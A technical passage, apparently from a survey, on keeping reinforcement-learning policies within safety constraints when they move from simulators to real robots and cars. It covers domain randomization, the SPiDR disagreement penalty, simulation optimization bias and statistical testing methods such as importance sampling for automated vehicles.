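The number comes from a simple worst case. Suppose the real system departs from the simulator with probability 0.001 at each step. After a departure, the simulated run would have had no further cost, but the real run has a cost of 1 at every later step, which adds up to 99 after discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. An episode has the weight of 100 undiscounted steps, and a departure can happen at any of them, so the expected extra cost is $100 \times 0.001 \times 99 = 9.9$. A mismatch in the starting state can occur only once per episode, so $\varepsilon_0$ would have to be 0.099, about a hundred times the per-step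 probability, to permit the same difference.

The further ahead the cost counts, the more a small mismatch matters:

| Discount factor | Highest possible total cost | Permitted difference if $\varepsilon_T = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 |

Li and colleagues used the second discount factor in their navigation tasks, with a discounted limit of 1.0. With those settings, a policy with no simulated cost could violate the limit if the mismatch were one step in a thousand. The bound in the last row rules out almost nothing.

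Errors compound because each wrong step changes the state in which the agent chooses its next action. A car that turns slightly less sharply than its simulated version ends up closer to the wall, where the policy has had less practice and the next error matters more. Rabiei and colleagues prove that the probability of any event during a run differs between the simulator and the real system by at most the sum of the largest mismatches at each step. With a mismatch of 0.001 per step, a policy that stays safe for 100 steps with probability 97.5% in the simulator could have a probability as low as 87.5% on the real system.

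These are worst cases, and a typical mismatch does far less damage. A policy keeps observing the state and can correct small deviations, and few deviations cause permanent problems. Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a noise-free simulator places the car at 2.000 meters and the real car stops at 2.001, the distributions do not overlap and the distance is 1, the same as if the two positions were a kilometer apart. The bound then exceeds the highest possible cost, which makes it useless. An engineer also cannot calculate $\varepsilon_T$ without data from the real system. The formula explains why a policy can do well in the simulator and still violate its constraints on the real system, but it seldom provides a usable estimate.

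### Training in many simulators at once

Engineers usually respond to the gap with domain randomization. They choose ranges for physical parameters such as friction, mass and motor strength, and the agent trains in many versions of the simulator with different values. If the real system resembles some of these versions, the policy should be able to control it. Writing $\xi$ for a set of parameter values, the constrained problem becomes

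$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[J_r^{\xi}(\pi)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\bigr]\le d,$$

where both averages run over the simulators.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on its average cost across training conditions and still be dangerous in one of them. Suppose a driving policy has a cost of 2 on a dry road, 6 on a damp one and 16 on a wet one, and all three are equally common in training. The average is 8, which is within a limit of 10. But if the real road is always wet, the cost is 16. An average over episodes can also hide bad episodes, but when those are due to chance, good episodes offset them. A car with worn tires has them in every episode, so no good episodes offset the bad ones.

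Randomization also fails when all the simulators share an error. In an example by As and colleagues, the agent makes a single choice and then stays forever either in a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, or in a state with neither. In every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and action B with probability 0.50. On the real system, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. If the cost limit allows a probability of at most 0.55, the agent chooses A, which earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation. On the real system, A breaks the limit, while B would have been safe. The example works however small the error is, because the best policy in simulation leaves no margin below the limit.

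Training with wider ranges of simulator parameters does not necessarily help. For example, As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car and tested them in a more detailed simulator that included the forces between the tires and the ground. They widened the range of the throttle parameter in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still broke the limit in the tests. The wider throttle range did not add the tire forces missing from the training simulator.

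### Charging for disagreement

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomization and adds a charge to the cost wherever the simulators disagree. (Three of its authors had also worked on ActSafe, which charges for disagreement among learned models.) The derivation begins with another bound on the real cost:

$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\bigr]+\frac{\gamma L_c}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\bigl[D_W^{\xi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

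The first term is the average simulated cost, which domain randomization already keeps under the limit. The second term measures how much higher the real cost might be. It contains the *Wasserstein distance* $D_W^{\xi}(s,a)$ between the next states that simulator $\xi$ and the real system produce. This distance is how far, on average, one system's outcomes would have to move to match the other's. For the car that stops at 2.001 meters instead of 2.000, it is one millimeter. The factor $L_c$ limits how much the future cost can change per unit change in the state.

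With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_c = 5$ per meter and simulators that are wrong by a millimeter per step, the second term is $99 \times 5 \times 0.001$, or about 0.5. That is much more useful than a total variation bound. But near an obstacle, a millimeter may separate a miss from a crash, which makes $L_c$ much larger. With $L_c = 100$ per meter, the term is 9.9 again.

The inner average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits. A policy can therefore reduce the second term by avoiding states in which the simulators are inaccurate. SPiDR encourages this by changing the cost of each step, but the true inaccuracy is unknown without real data, so it needs a substitute. At every step of training, it passes the current state and action to $n$ randomized simulators and compares their predictions of the next state. The variance of these predictions, summed over all the components of the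 state, is the disagreement $v(s,a)$, and the agent learns with the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,v(s,a),$$

where the engineer chooses the pessimism weight $\kappa$. Suppose four simulators predict that the car's next position on a slow straight is 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 meters. The variance is 0.0002, and with $\kappa = 45$ the charge is a negligible 0.009. In a fast bend they predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 meters. Now the variance is 0.025 and the charge is about 1.1, as much as a typical unsafe step. The agent learns to take the bend more slowly even if it never crashed there in simulation.

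Everything else in the training stays the same, and any algorithm for constrained problems will work. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

SPiDR's theorem follows from the bound. If the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term everywhere, the real cost cannot exceed the simulated cost plus the penalties, so a policy that keeps this sum within the limit also meets the limit on the real system. Like the guarantees for ActSafe and SBSRL, the theorem covers only the expected cost.

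The guarantee thus depends on whether disagreement among simulators covers their error about reality. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_W^{\xi}(s,a)\;\le\; C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n,$$

where $C_1$ to $C_4$ do not depend on the state or the action. The last two terms shrink as $n$ grows. The term $C_2\,\varepsilon$ does not, because $\varepsilon$ limits the KL divergence between the real system and the mixture of all the simulators. This divergence is infinite if something can happen on the real system that cannot happen in any simulator. The assumption therefore excludes the robot's cable from the start. The proof also requires some minimum spread among the predictions, because simulators that agree completely produce no charge, however wrong they are. An engineer who does not know $\varepsilon$ cannot calculate how large $\kappa$ must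 be. Tangri and Calliess add that the guarantee belongs to the training procedure and its assumed range of simulators. It does not certify a particular trained policy on a particular machine.

There is some evidence that disagreement among simulators works as a substitute. As and colleagues built six pairs of training and test simulators and found that the penalties exceeded the actual increase in cost in all six, though only barely for a walking humanoid. This result is more impressive because the test simulators also differed in properties that had been constant in training. The quadruped, for instance, trained with varying motor strength but constant friction, then ran on more slippery ground. Disagreement about the effects of motor strength helped protect it from an error in friction, probably because unstable states magnify every error. For a pole on a cart, the simulators disagreed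 most when the pole was nearly upright and the motor was pushing, which is also when small errors of any kind matter most.

### Trials on a race car and a walking robot

After training policies in simulation, As and colleagues tested them in five trials on the remote-controlled car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal among three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle had a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions had higher costs, and each time step outside the arena had a cost of 1. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards, move sideways or turn, and all policies received the same sequences of commands. A time step had a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme leg movements can make the legs collide and the robot fall.

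Plain domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both the real car and the real Go1, while SPiDR met it on both. The Go1 result held with two different learning algorithms. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the policies from plain domain randomization drove fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality, so the additional caution reduced reward only slightly.

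The contrast is large enough to show up in a handful of trials, but so few trials cannot establish that violations are rare. As and colleagues call the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that it uses no data from the real system, but this is only partly accurate. They recommend starting with a high pessimism weight and lowering it in trials on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the limit. On the car, they tried weights of 65, 60, 55 and 45, as well as plain domain randomization, which corresponds to a weight of zero. The first deployment is zero-shot, and it is safe if the first weight is high enough. But the final weight is chosen using real trials, so the final policy's compliance is partly a result of that selection.

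A simpler remedy would be to train with a stricter limit, which As and colleagues tried on the car with simulated limits of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but stayed too high. With a limit of 0, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. A stricter limit also requires the same caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

### Other robust methods and the price of caution

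A *robust* constrained method replaces the average over simulators with the worst case. The designer specifies a set of systems that might be the real one, and the policy has to meet the limit in each of them:

$$\max_{\xi}\,J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\le d.$$

If the real system is in the set, the policy is safe there. In the road example, the policy would need a cost of at most 10 on the wet road, so it would have to drive more slowly even if the real road were always dry. Such a policy is also hard to find. Weak motors may give the lowest reward and strong motors the highest cost, so the algorithm has to search for both worst cases while it learns. Some methods of this kind have proofs of safety, but As and colleagues note that these methods are hard to scale and require large changes to the usual training software.

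RAMU, by Queeney and Benosman, is easier to scale but has no formal safety guarantee. It trains in a single simulator and uses risk measures, a family that includes CVaR, to make its estimates of future reward and cost more cautious. On four simulated tasks with altered physics, As and colleagues found RAMU's results comparable to SPiDR's. On the simulated race car, where the training model lacked tire forces, only SPiDR met the limit.

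On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials (standard error 4.8 percentage points) and fell in the others, whereas SPiDR completed every trial. This is not a fair test of cautious estimates, because RAMU trained with its default settings and without domain randomization, which As and colleagues consider the main reason for the falls. They add that the two techniques could be combined, but nobody has yet shown how well the combination works on the robot.

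Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a method that Hsu and colleagues published in 2023, adds a stage between simulation and deployment. The policy first trains in an ordinary simulator and then adapts in a more realistic environment, with a learned shield that overrides dangerous actions. This intermediate environment must reproduce the relevant features of the real one, and it takes effort to build and run. Any feature missing from both stages will still be new to the policy when it is deployed.

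Rabiei and colleagues deal with a narrower mismatch that they can describe exactly. A drone moves sideways by tilting, and its tilt affects its position but not the other way around. They train the policy in a simplified model in which the drone instantly takes on whatever tilt the policy requests. In the full model, a conventional controller turns the drone towards that tilt, which takes time. If the policy stays safe for $T$ steps in the simplified model with probability at least $1-\delta$, then in the full model it does so with probability at least

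$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

The error, which is the difference between requested and actual tilt, starts at $e_0$, and a fraction $\alpha$ of it remains after each step. The requested tilt changes by at most $D$ in total over the flight, and each unit of change adds $\beta$ to the error. $L$ measures how strongly the error affects the drone's next position and speed. With $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 1$, a fast controller with $\alpha = 0.5$ guarantees a probability of 87.5%, while a slow one with $\alpha = 0.9$ guarantees only 47.5%. The designer can compensate by training with a smaller $\delta$ or by making the policy change its requests less abruptly.

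In simulated flights from 100 starting points, the drone crossed the boundary only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. The direction of this effect agrees with the theorem, but the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the expected number of unsafe steps per flight to be at most 0.025, whereas the training limited the discounted share of unsafe steps to 0.025, which is far looser. The simulated drone also had no random disturbances. Without them, even a tiny tilt error produces a total variation distance of 1, so no finite $L$ exists. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is exact apart from the tilt, so it does not cover wind or a wrong mass.

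Rabiei and colleagues note that earlier work on safe transfer typically assumes bounded disturbances or limits only the expected total cost. Their examples are Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, SPiDR and a 2025 paper by Zubia, Simão and Jansen on the robust transfer of safety-constrained agents. Their own guarantee concerns the probability of staying safe throughout a flight.

The reward a robust method gives up depends on how its caution compares with the actual mismatch. SPiDR's theorem does not bound this loss, and an agent may avoid states that are safe in reality because the simulators' predictions for them differ. SPiDR came close to the best achievable reward in four of the six pairs of simulators. Tangri and Calliess tested it on three other tasks, with 20 training runs each. It stayed within the limit on all three but earned less reward than their own method, which tests each new policy on data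 from a safe baseline before installing it.

They also found it hard to choose the pessimism weight. They followed the published advice to start with penalties about as large as the highest cost of a single step. This gave weights 7 to 70 times as high as those they eventually chose through trials on the altered simulators. In a task where the agent crosses a frozen lake, no policy could have met the cost limit at the starting weight, so the learning algorithm would have used all its updates to lower the cost and none to reach the goal.

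## Whether optimistic exploration makes the transfer riskier

Any policy trained in a simulator can break its constraint on the real system, whether or not the agent explored optimistically. Optimism might increase this risk by leading the agent to simulator errors that work in its favor, but it might also reduce the risk by leading the agent to safer behavior.

### What disagreement among critics measures

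Optimism normally corrects itself, but in a simulator it corrects only the agent's errors about the simulator.

The action in the earlier example has an average cost of 0.08 in simulation, and the limit is 0.10. After 10,000 simulated trials its pessimistic estimate is 0.094, so even an agent that is pessimistic about cost adopts it. If the real cost is 0.14, the simulated average is wrong by 0.06, more than four times the margin of error. The critics' disagreement does not reveal this error, because it measures epistemic uncertainty about the simulator, which shrinks as simulated trials accumulate, while the simulator's own error stays at 0.06.

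Optimism can make this worse because it determines which actions the agent collects data on. An agent that has tried the action only 100 times still has a pessimistic estimate of about 0.22 and avoids the action. An optimistic explorer tries the action thousands of times because it is uncertain, then adopts it. The cautious agent was right by accident, since it would also have rejected an action with a real cost of 0.05 on equally little data, but optimistic exploration removes even this accidental protection.

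The theory has the same gap. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) note in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that epistemic uncertainty provably guides exploration only if the model is calibrated. A model trained only in a simulator is at best calibrated for that simulator.

The best reply is to measure disagreement among simulators with different physics instead, as SPiDR does to set its penalty. In an example run of a four-legged robot by As and colleagues, this disagreement spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped. Critics' estimates for an action converge once they have enough data on it, but simulators with different friction keep giving different results however often the agent tries it. An agent could therefore explore optimistically and still learn to avoid states where the simulators disagree, because the penalty is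 part of the cost that its critics learn. As and colleagues did not vary optimism, so their results don't show how well this combination works.

Disagreement among a model's predictions can rank its errors well and still understate their size. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a *learned simulator* of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state and then continues from its own predictions, making five predictions at each step. A hundred steps ahead, which is two seconds of walking, the disagreement among the five had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the errors. But only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at a hundred steps, so no single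 pessimism weight is right for both.

The rank correlation also doesn't carry over to critics in an ordinary simulator. Singh compared the predictions with recordings from the system the network imitates, and the network may have trained on those recordings. Critics in an ordinary simulator have received no data from the real system, so they have no comparable basis for ranking their errors about it.

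### Searching until an error looks like success

Suppose an engineer has 20 candidate policies, each with a real cost of 11. The limit is 10, so none of them is acceptable. The estimated cost of each policy differs from its real cost by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A given policy appears safe if its error is −1 or lower, which has a probability of 15.9%. The probability that at least one of the 20 appears safe is

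$$1-(1-0.159)^{20}\approx 0.97.$$

The lowest of the 20 estimates averages about 9.1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the estimate for whichever policy looks best is nearly 2 too low on average.

The remedy depends on where the errors come from. If the engineer tested each policy in too few episodes, new episodes will help, because the chosen policy has only a 16% chance of passing a second test of the same size and a lower chance of passing a longer one. But if the simulator has the wrong friction and this happens to favor the chosen policy, every new simulated episode will repeat the error.

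Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the general effect *simulation optimization bias*. They consider an agent that trains in $n$ simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the average return in those simulators of the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ its average return over all the simulators the engineer might have drawn. Then

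$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Bigr]-\max_\theta J(\theta)\;\ge\;0.$$

On average, the best training score is therefore at least as high as the best true score of any policy, even if the errors in the physical parameters average out to zero. Drawing more simulators tends to shrink this gap. Adding policies whose true scores are no better can only widen it, and optimistic exploration may do this by bringing more policies into the search. But the formula only compares training simulators with others from the same family, so it leaves out any physics missing from all of them.

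Singh's experiments include a clear case of a policy exploiting simulator errors. Singh rebuilt the ANYmal simulator from a recording of 10,000 time steps in which the robot never falls, and then trained policies inside three rebuilt versions. Their returns in the learned simulators were 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original developers' version. In a separate physics simulation, all three fell in every one of 80 episodes, while the policy with the lower return fell in 10% of them. The rebuilt simulators had produced a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. The failed policies had also moved into states and commands that lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a competent policy. (This is a single-author preprint, and Singh built the physics simulation by hand and used no real robot.)

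Penalizing uncertainty did not reliably solve the problem. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five predictions per step and subtracted their disagreement from the reward. One policy then stood still, and another fell in every episode. In a different simulator trained on much more data, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated episode after one step.

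These agents received no bonus for uncertainty, so ordinary reinforcement learning already searches widely enough to find errors like these, which weakens the case against optimism. Doubling the 20 candidates in the example to 40 raises the probability of a false pass only from 97% to 99.9%. Optimism would matter much more if the agent otherwise compared very few different policies, since going from 5 candidates to 20 raises the probability from 58% to 97%.

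The errors of real policies are not independent either, because similar policies rely on the same simulated physics. If half of the error variance is common to all 20 candidates, the probability of a false pass drops to about 65%, and if all 20 have the same error, it drops to 16%, as for a single policy. An agent that explores more varied behavior may compare policies whose errors have less in common, which would raise the probability again. The size of that increase depends on the task and the simulator.

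### Policies that end near the cost limit

An agent that can gain reward by incurring more cost tends to end up near the cost limit, because the Lagrange multiplier falls whenever the agent is under the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the real cost differs from the simulated cost by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A policy with a simulated cost of 10 then has a 50% chance of breaking the limit on the real system. The chance is 16% at a simulated cost of 9 and about 2% at 8. If optimistic exploration finds ways to gain more reward by raising the cost to the limit, it could remove a policy's safety margin.

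In the simulated building, both of the risk-averse agents that McCarthy and colleagues trained ended close to the cost limit of 720. The average cost of the worst episodes would exceed the limit if it rose by 2.4% for ORAC, or by 2.9% for WCSAC, which doesn't explore optimistically. This difference is tiny compared with the variation between training runs, so the small margins probably come from the constraint and the multiplier rather than from optimism.

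Optimistic agents can also finish far below the cost limit. In the speed tasks, COX-Q's test costs were close to zero, which Li and colleagues attribute to off-policy learning and to critics that discard the lowest cost predictions. The margin a policy keeps therefore depends heavily on how the agent estimates cost. An engineer can check the margin before deployment and train with a stricter limit if it is too small. However, a stricter limit was not enough on the race car that As and colleagues tested.

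### What optimistic exploration can gain

In the guarded maze, the clearest example of optimism leading to a safer choice, ORAC settled on the long path more often than WCSAC did. The long path has a cost of 4 and the limit is 5, so the simulator could underestimate that cost by almost 1 without making the choice unsafe. The short path has a cost of 20 when the guard is there, so a moderate error in the simulator would not reverse the ranking of the two. But if one route were safer by only 0.5, an error of that size could make the less safe route look better, and a more thorough search would find that route more reliably.

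Wider data can also improve the cost estimates. Singh's simulators were rebuilt without examples of failure. When the robot was going to fall within 0.2 seconds, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases, even with its correct recent movements as input. A cost critic that has learned only from safe behavior may have the same weakness. An optimistic explorer has more accidents in training, which can give the critic examples of failure without harming anyone if the training takes place in a simulator.

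More varied data may not be enough, though. Singh later generated 6 million time steps, about half from a competent policy and the rest from weaker policies, heavy noise and random movement. One of the resulting simulators was more accurate than the original developers' version at predicting the test physics one step ahead, but the policies trained in it still didn't walk. Singh traces part of this failure to mistakes in the training setup, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of more varied data. In COX-Q's navigation tasks, switching optimistic exploration on or off made little difference.

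Accidents in simulation also depend on the simulator's physics, which may be inaccurate. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the agent may learn precisely when a robot slips in simulation and still misjudge when it will slip on the real floor.

A frozen policy has no exploration bonus that could cause the deployed controller to try something uncertain. But the target policy may still include a maneuver that the agent discovered only because of the bonus and whose cost the simulator underestimates.

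### When the bonus acts on the real system

An agent that keeps exploring after deployment tries uncertain actions on the machine itself. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, describe an agent that learns a model of the system and chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the next state. Suppose a parking maneuver has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1, while another has a return of 9 and an uncertainty of 3. With $\lambda = 0$ the agent chooses the familiar maneuver. With $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 11 and 12, so it tries the other one on the real car. The objective contains no cost limit, so nothing in it prevents the agent from trying a maneuver that ends at a wall.

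The method works well for maximizing reward. Sukhija and colleagues report that a remote-controlled car learned a difficult parking maneuver in 20 real episodes and performed better than it did with the leading earlier method. The agent's uncertainty is now about the real system, so trying a misjudged maneuver corrects the estimate of that maneuver's real return.

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) makes a related theoretical argument for exploration. It shows that when the simulator's error is much larger than the error an engineer can accept, transferring the best simulated policy fails in general, but policies that explore effectively in the simulator may still collect useful data on the real system. The proposed algorithm also spends a quarter of its real episodes measuring the return of the best simulated policy, in case that policy works. However, the argument is about reward and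 does not establish a limit on the harm exploration may cause.

Data from the simulator can delay the correction. Suppose an action costs 0.08 in simulation and 0.14 in reality, and an agent adds its real trials of that action to 10,000 simulated ones. If the agent is pessimistic about cost, it drops the action when the upper end of its range passes 0.10, after about 1,400 real trials. If it is optimistic about cost, it waits until the lower end passes 0.10, which takes about 9,800. If each unit of cost is an accident, the pessimistic agent causes roughly 190 accidents before dropping the action, and the optimistic agent causes 1,370. The optimistic agent would have needed only about 1,150 real trials if it had discarded the simulated ones. An agent that is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost avoids the longer delay, although its bonus may lead it to try more actions whose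 cost the simulator underestimates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) compares learning with and without a penalty for uncertainty on a real car, using about 15 minutes of driving per experiment. With the penalty, the car had fewer high-speed collisions while learning and drove at similar speeds. After training, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs. The experiment didn't test a bonus for uncertainty, so it doesn't show what effect optimism would have had.

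### The comparison that would settle it

Optimistic exploration clearly adds risk if the agent keeps learning after deployment, because the bonus rewards it for trying untested actions on the real system, where they can do damage. If the policy is frozen before deployment, the arguments don't settle whether optimism raises or lowers the constraint cost on the real system. Singh's policies failed without any optimism, and even the closest experiments are incomplete tests of its effect.

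| Experiment | What differed between the agents | Where the researchers measured the outcome | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Optimistic exploration, with the same critics | Training simulator | Yes |
| As and colleagues | Charge for disagreement among simulators | Altered simulators and two real robots | Yes |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* | Penalty for uncertainty | Real car | No |
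| Sukhija and colleagues | Bonus for uncertainty | Real car | No |

A decisive experiment would train two versions of an agent with the same simulator, critics, constraint and number of steps, and switch only the optimistic shift on or off. The researchers would then freeze both target policies and measure their costs in the training simulator and on systems that neither agent had encountered. Some of these could be simulators with different friction or delayed actions, and at least one should be a real machine. The effect of optimism on the transfer is

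$$\Delta=\bigl(C^{\text{shifted}}_{\text{on}}-C^{\text{sim}}_{\text{on}}\bigr)-\bigl(C^{\text{shifted}}_{\text{off}}-C^{\text{sim}}_{\text{off}}\bigr),$$

where "on" and "off" refer to the optimistic shift and $C$ is the average cost. Suppose the optimistic agent's cost rises from 8 to 12 and the other agent's from 6 to 9. The optimistic policy is then worse by 3 on the shifted system, but 2 of that was already visible in the simulator, and $\Delta$ is only 1. An engineer needs both numbers, because ordinary simulator tests can detect the 2 but not the 1.

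The experiment would need many more training runs than usual. ORAC's tail cost had a standard deviation of 3.5 between runs in the harder of McCarthy and colleagues' two robot tasks. If the rise in cost varied as much, the experiment would need about 48 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 at the usual 5% significance level, whereas Li and colleagues trained at most ten.

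Repeating the comparison at several strengths of optimism would help identify the cause. If optimistic agents exploit simulator errors, $\Delta$ should grow with the strength of optimism, and the final policies should spend more time in states where the simulator is inaccurate. In that case, SPiDR's penalty should reduce the effect. If optimism mainly finds safer routes, $\Delta$ could be zero or negative in tasks with a clearly safer alternative, such as the maze. Agents that keep learning after deployment could be tested by letting both versions continue to explore on the shifted systems and counting the cost from the first step.

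## Testing a policy before it is deployed

An engineer can test a frozen policy without knowing whether optimistic exploration made it riskier, because a test measures what the policy does, however it was trained. The most direct test is to run the policy many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes too many runs, and doing it on the real system puts an unproven policy in control. Two other kinds of test are meant to avoid these problems. One makes dangerous situations more frequent, and the other reuses records of a policy already known to be safe.

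### What a record without failures proves

A failure can be any event the engineer wants to rule out, such as an episode that exceeds the cost limit. If a policy fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

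The last column of the table gives the chance that a policy with a 1% failure rate per trial would complete the same test without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure probability | Chance of passing for a policy that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | practically zero |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically zero |

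The SPiDR policy of As and colleagues completed all ten trials on the four-legged robot. Its true failure rate may well be very low, but ten trials are too few to rule out a rate of one in four.

Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is almost seven months of testing around the clock. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 47,000 trials in total for the same bound. A test this strict also rejects acceptable policies. A policy with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing, and one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance.

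The bound also requires the trials to resemble the conditions of use. Ten walks across a dry floor provide little independent evidence about wet floors. Trials that the engineer used to choose among policies or settings don't count either, since the chosen policy may have been lucky in them.

Simulated trials can be run by the thousand, but they bound only a policy's failure rate in the simulator. In the SMARTS driving tests, a car with no collisions in 2,000 episodes would have had an upper bound of 0.15% on its collision rate. COX-Q's 12 collisions at the intersection give an upper bound of just under 1%. If one real trip in 500 involves an event that is missing from the simulator, and the policy fails whenever it occurs, the real failure rate is at least 0.2%, even after a million simulated trips without a failure.

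### Making dangerous situations more frequent

Most simulated miles are uneventful too. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that safer systems encounter fewer dangerous situations, which leaves less data on how they handle them. In rare-event testing, the tester makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects the result for their increased frequency.

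Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one trip out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 5% of those trips. The crash rate is five in a million, so 2,000 ordinary trips would most likely contain no crash. If the tester makes the cut-in happen in half of the 2,000 trips, the car faces about 1,000 cut-ins and crashes about 50 times. A trip with a cut-in is $0.5/0.0001 = 5{,}000$ times more likely in the test than on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is $50/5{,}000/2{,}000$, or five in a million, which matches the rate on the road.

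In general, let $P(x)$ be the probability of a course of events $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The crash rate is then

$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{crash in } x_i],$$

where the indicator is 1 if trip $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. This technique is called *importance sampling*. On average the estimate is correct if the test can produce every course of events that could end in a crash. If it never produces a child running out from behind a van, the estimate leaves out those crashes.

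Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability that, at selected moments, one of the other cars in their simulator makes a hostile maneuver. Otherwise, these cars drive like recorded human drivers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on a simpler version of this task because almost every time step was harmless and gave the network nothing to learn from. They therefore deleted the harmless steps, more than 99% of the data, and joined up the remaining ones.

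Estimating one driving program's crash rate on a two-lane highway to within 30% required 190 million tests of 400 meters each in ordinary simulation, but only about 91,000 in simulated hostile traffic. The raw crash rate in the hostile traffic was some 20,000 times the normal rate, but the number of tests fell only about 2,100-fold because the crashes have unequal weights in the estimate. About 30 equally weighted crashes would be enough for this precision, while the accelerated test needed roughly 290.

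An earlier version of the network learned from data it collected with its own current policy, and its tests underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they also had the result of ordinary simulation, which is normally impractical for a tester to run.

A real car also drove on two test tracks among virtual cars, which software inserted into the data its driving program received. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban track. Using a real car removes any error from simulating its braking or steering, but a model still determines how other drivers behave. The method varied traffic and road layout but left out conditions such as weather.

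### A driving test for automated cars

The same group at the University of Michigan has since built a wider assessment around this method. The first version, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), combined a Driver Licensing Test with a Driving Intelligence Test. In the current version, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, the licensing test is called the Behavioral Competency Test.

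The competency test covers prepared situations, such as another car cutting in. The testers work out how hard the car would have to brake and compare this with how human drivers brake. They then concentrate on the difficult cases, leaving out those that are trivial or impossible to survive. If the car passes every case, they certify the skill with a stated confidence. That confidence depends on assuming that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Without this assumption, 36 randomly drawn cases without a collision would only put an upper bound of 8% on the failure rate. The assumption is questionable for neural networks, whose failures Liu, Wang and colleagues themselves call unpredictable.

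The intelligence test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate over whole trips. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to model them directly, so each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjust these chances until the mix of crash types resembles real statistics. At each moment, the software multiplies how often humans make a maneuver by how likely it is to cause a crash, and looks for the maneuver with the highest product. It estimates the crash likelihood using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. A learned policy may fail where a human would not, and although the estimate would still be unbiased, the test would not speed up the discovery of such failures.

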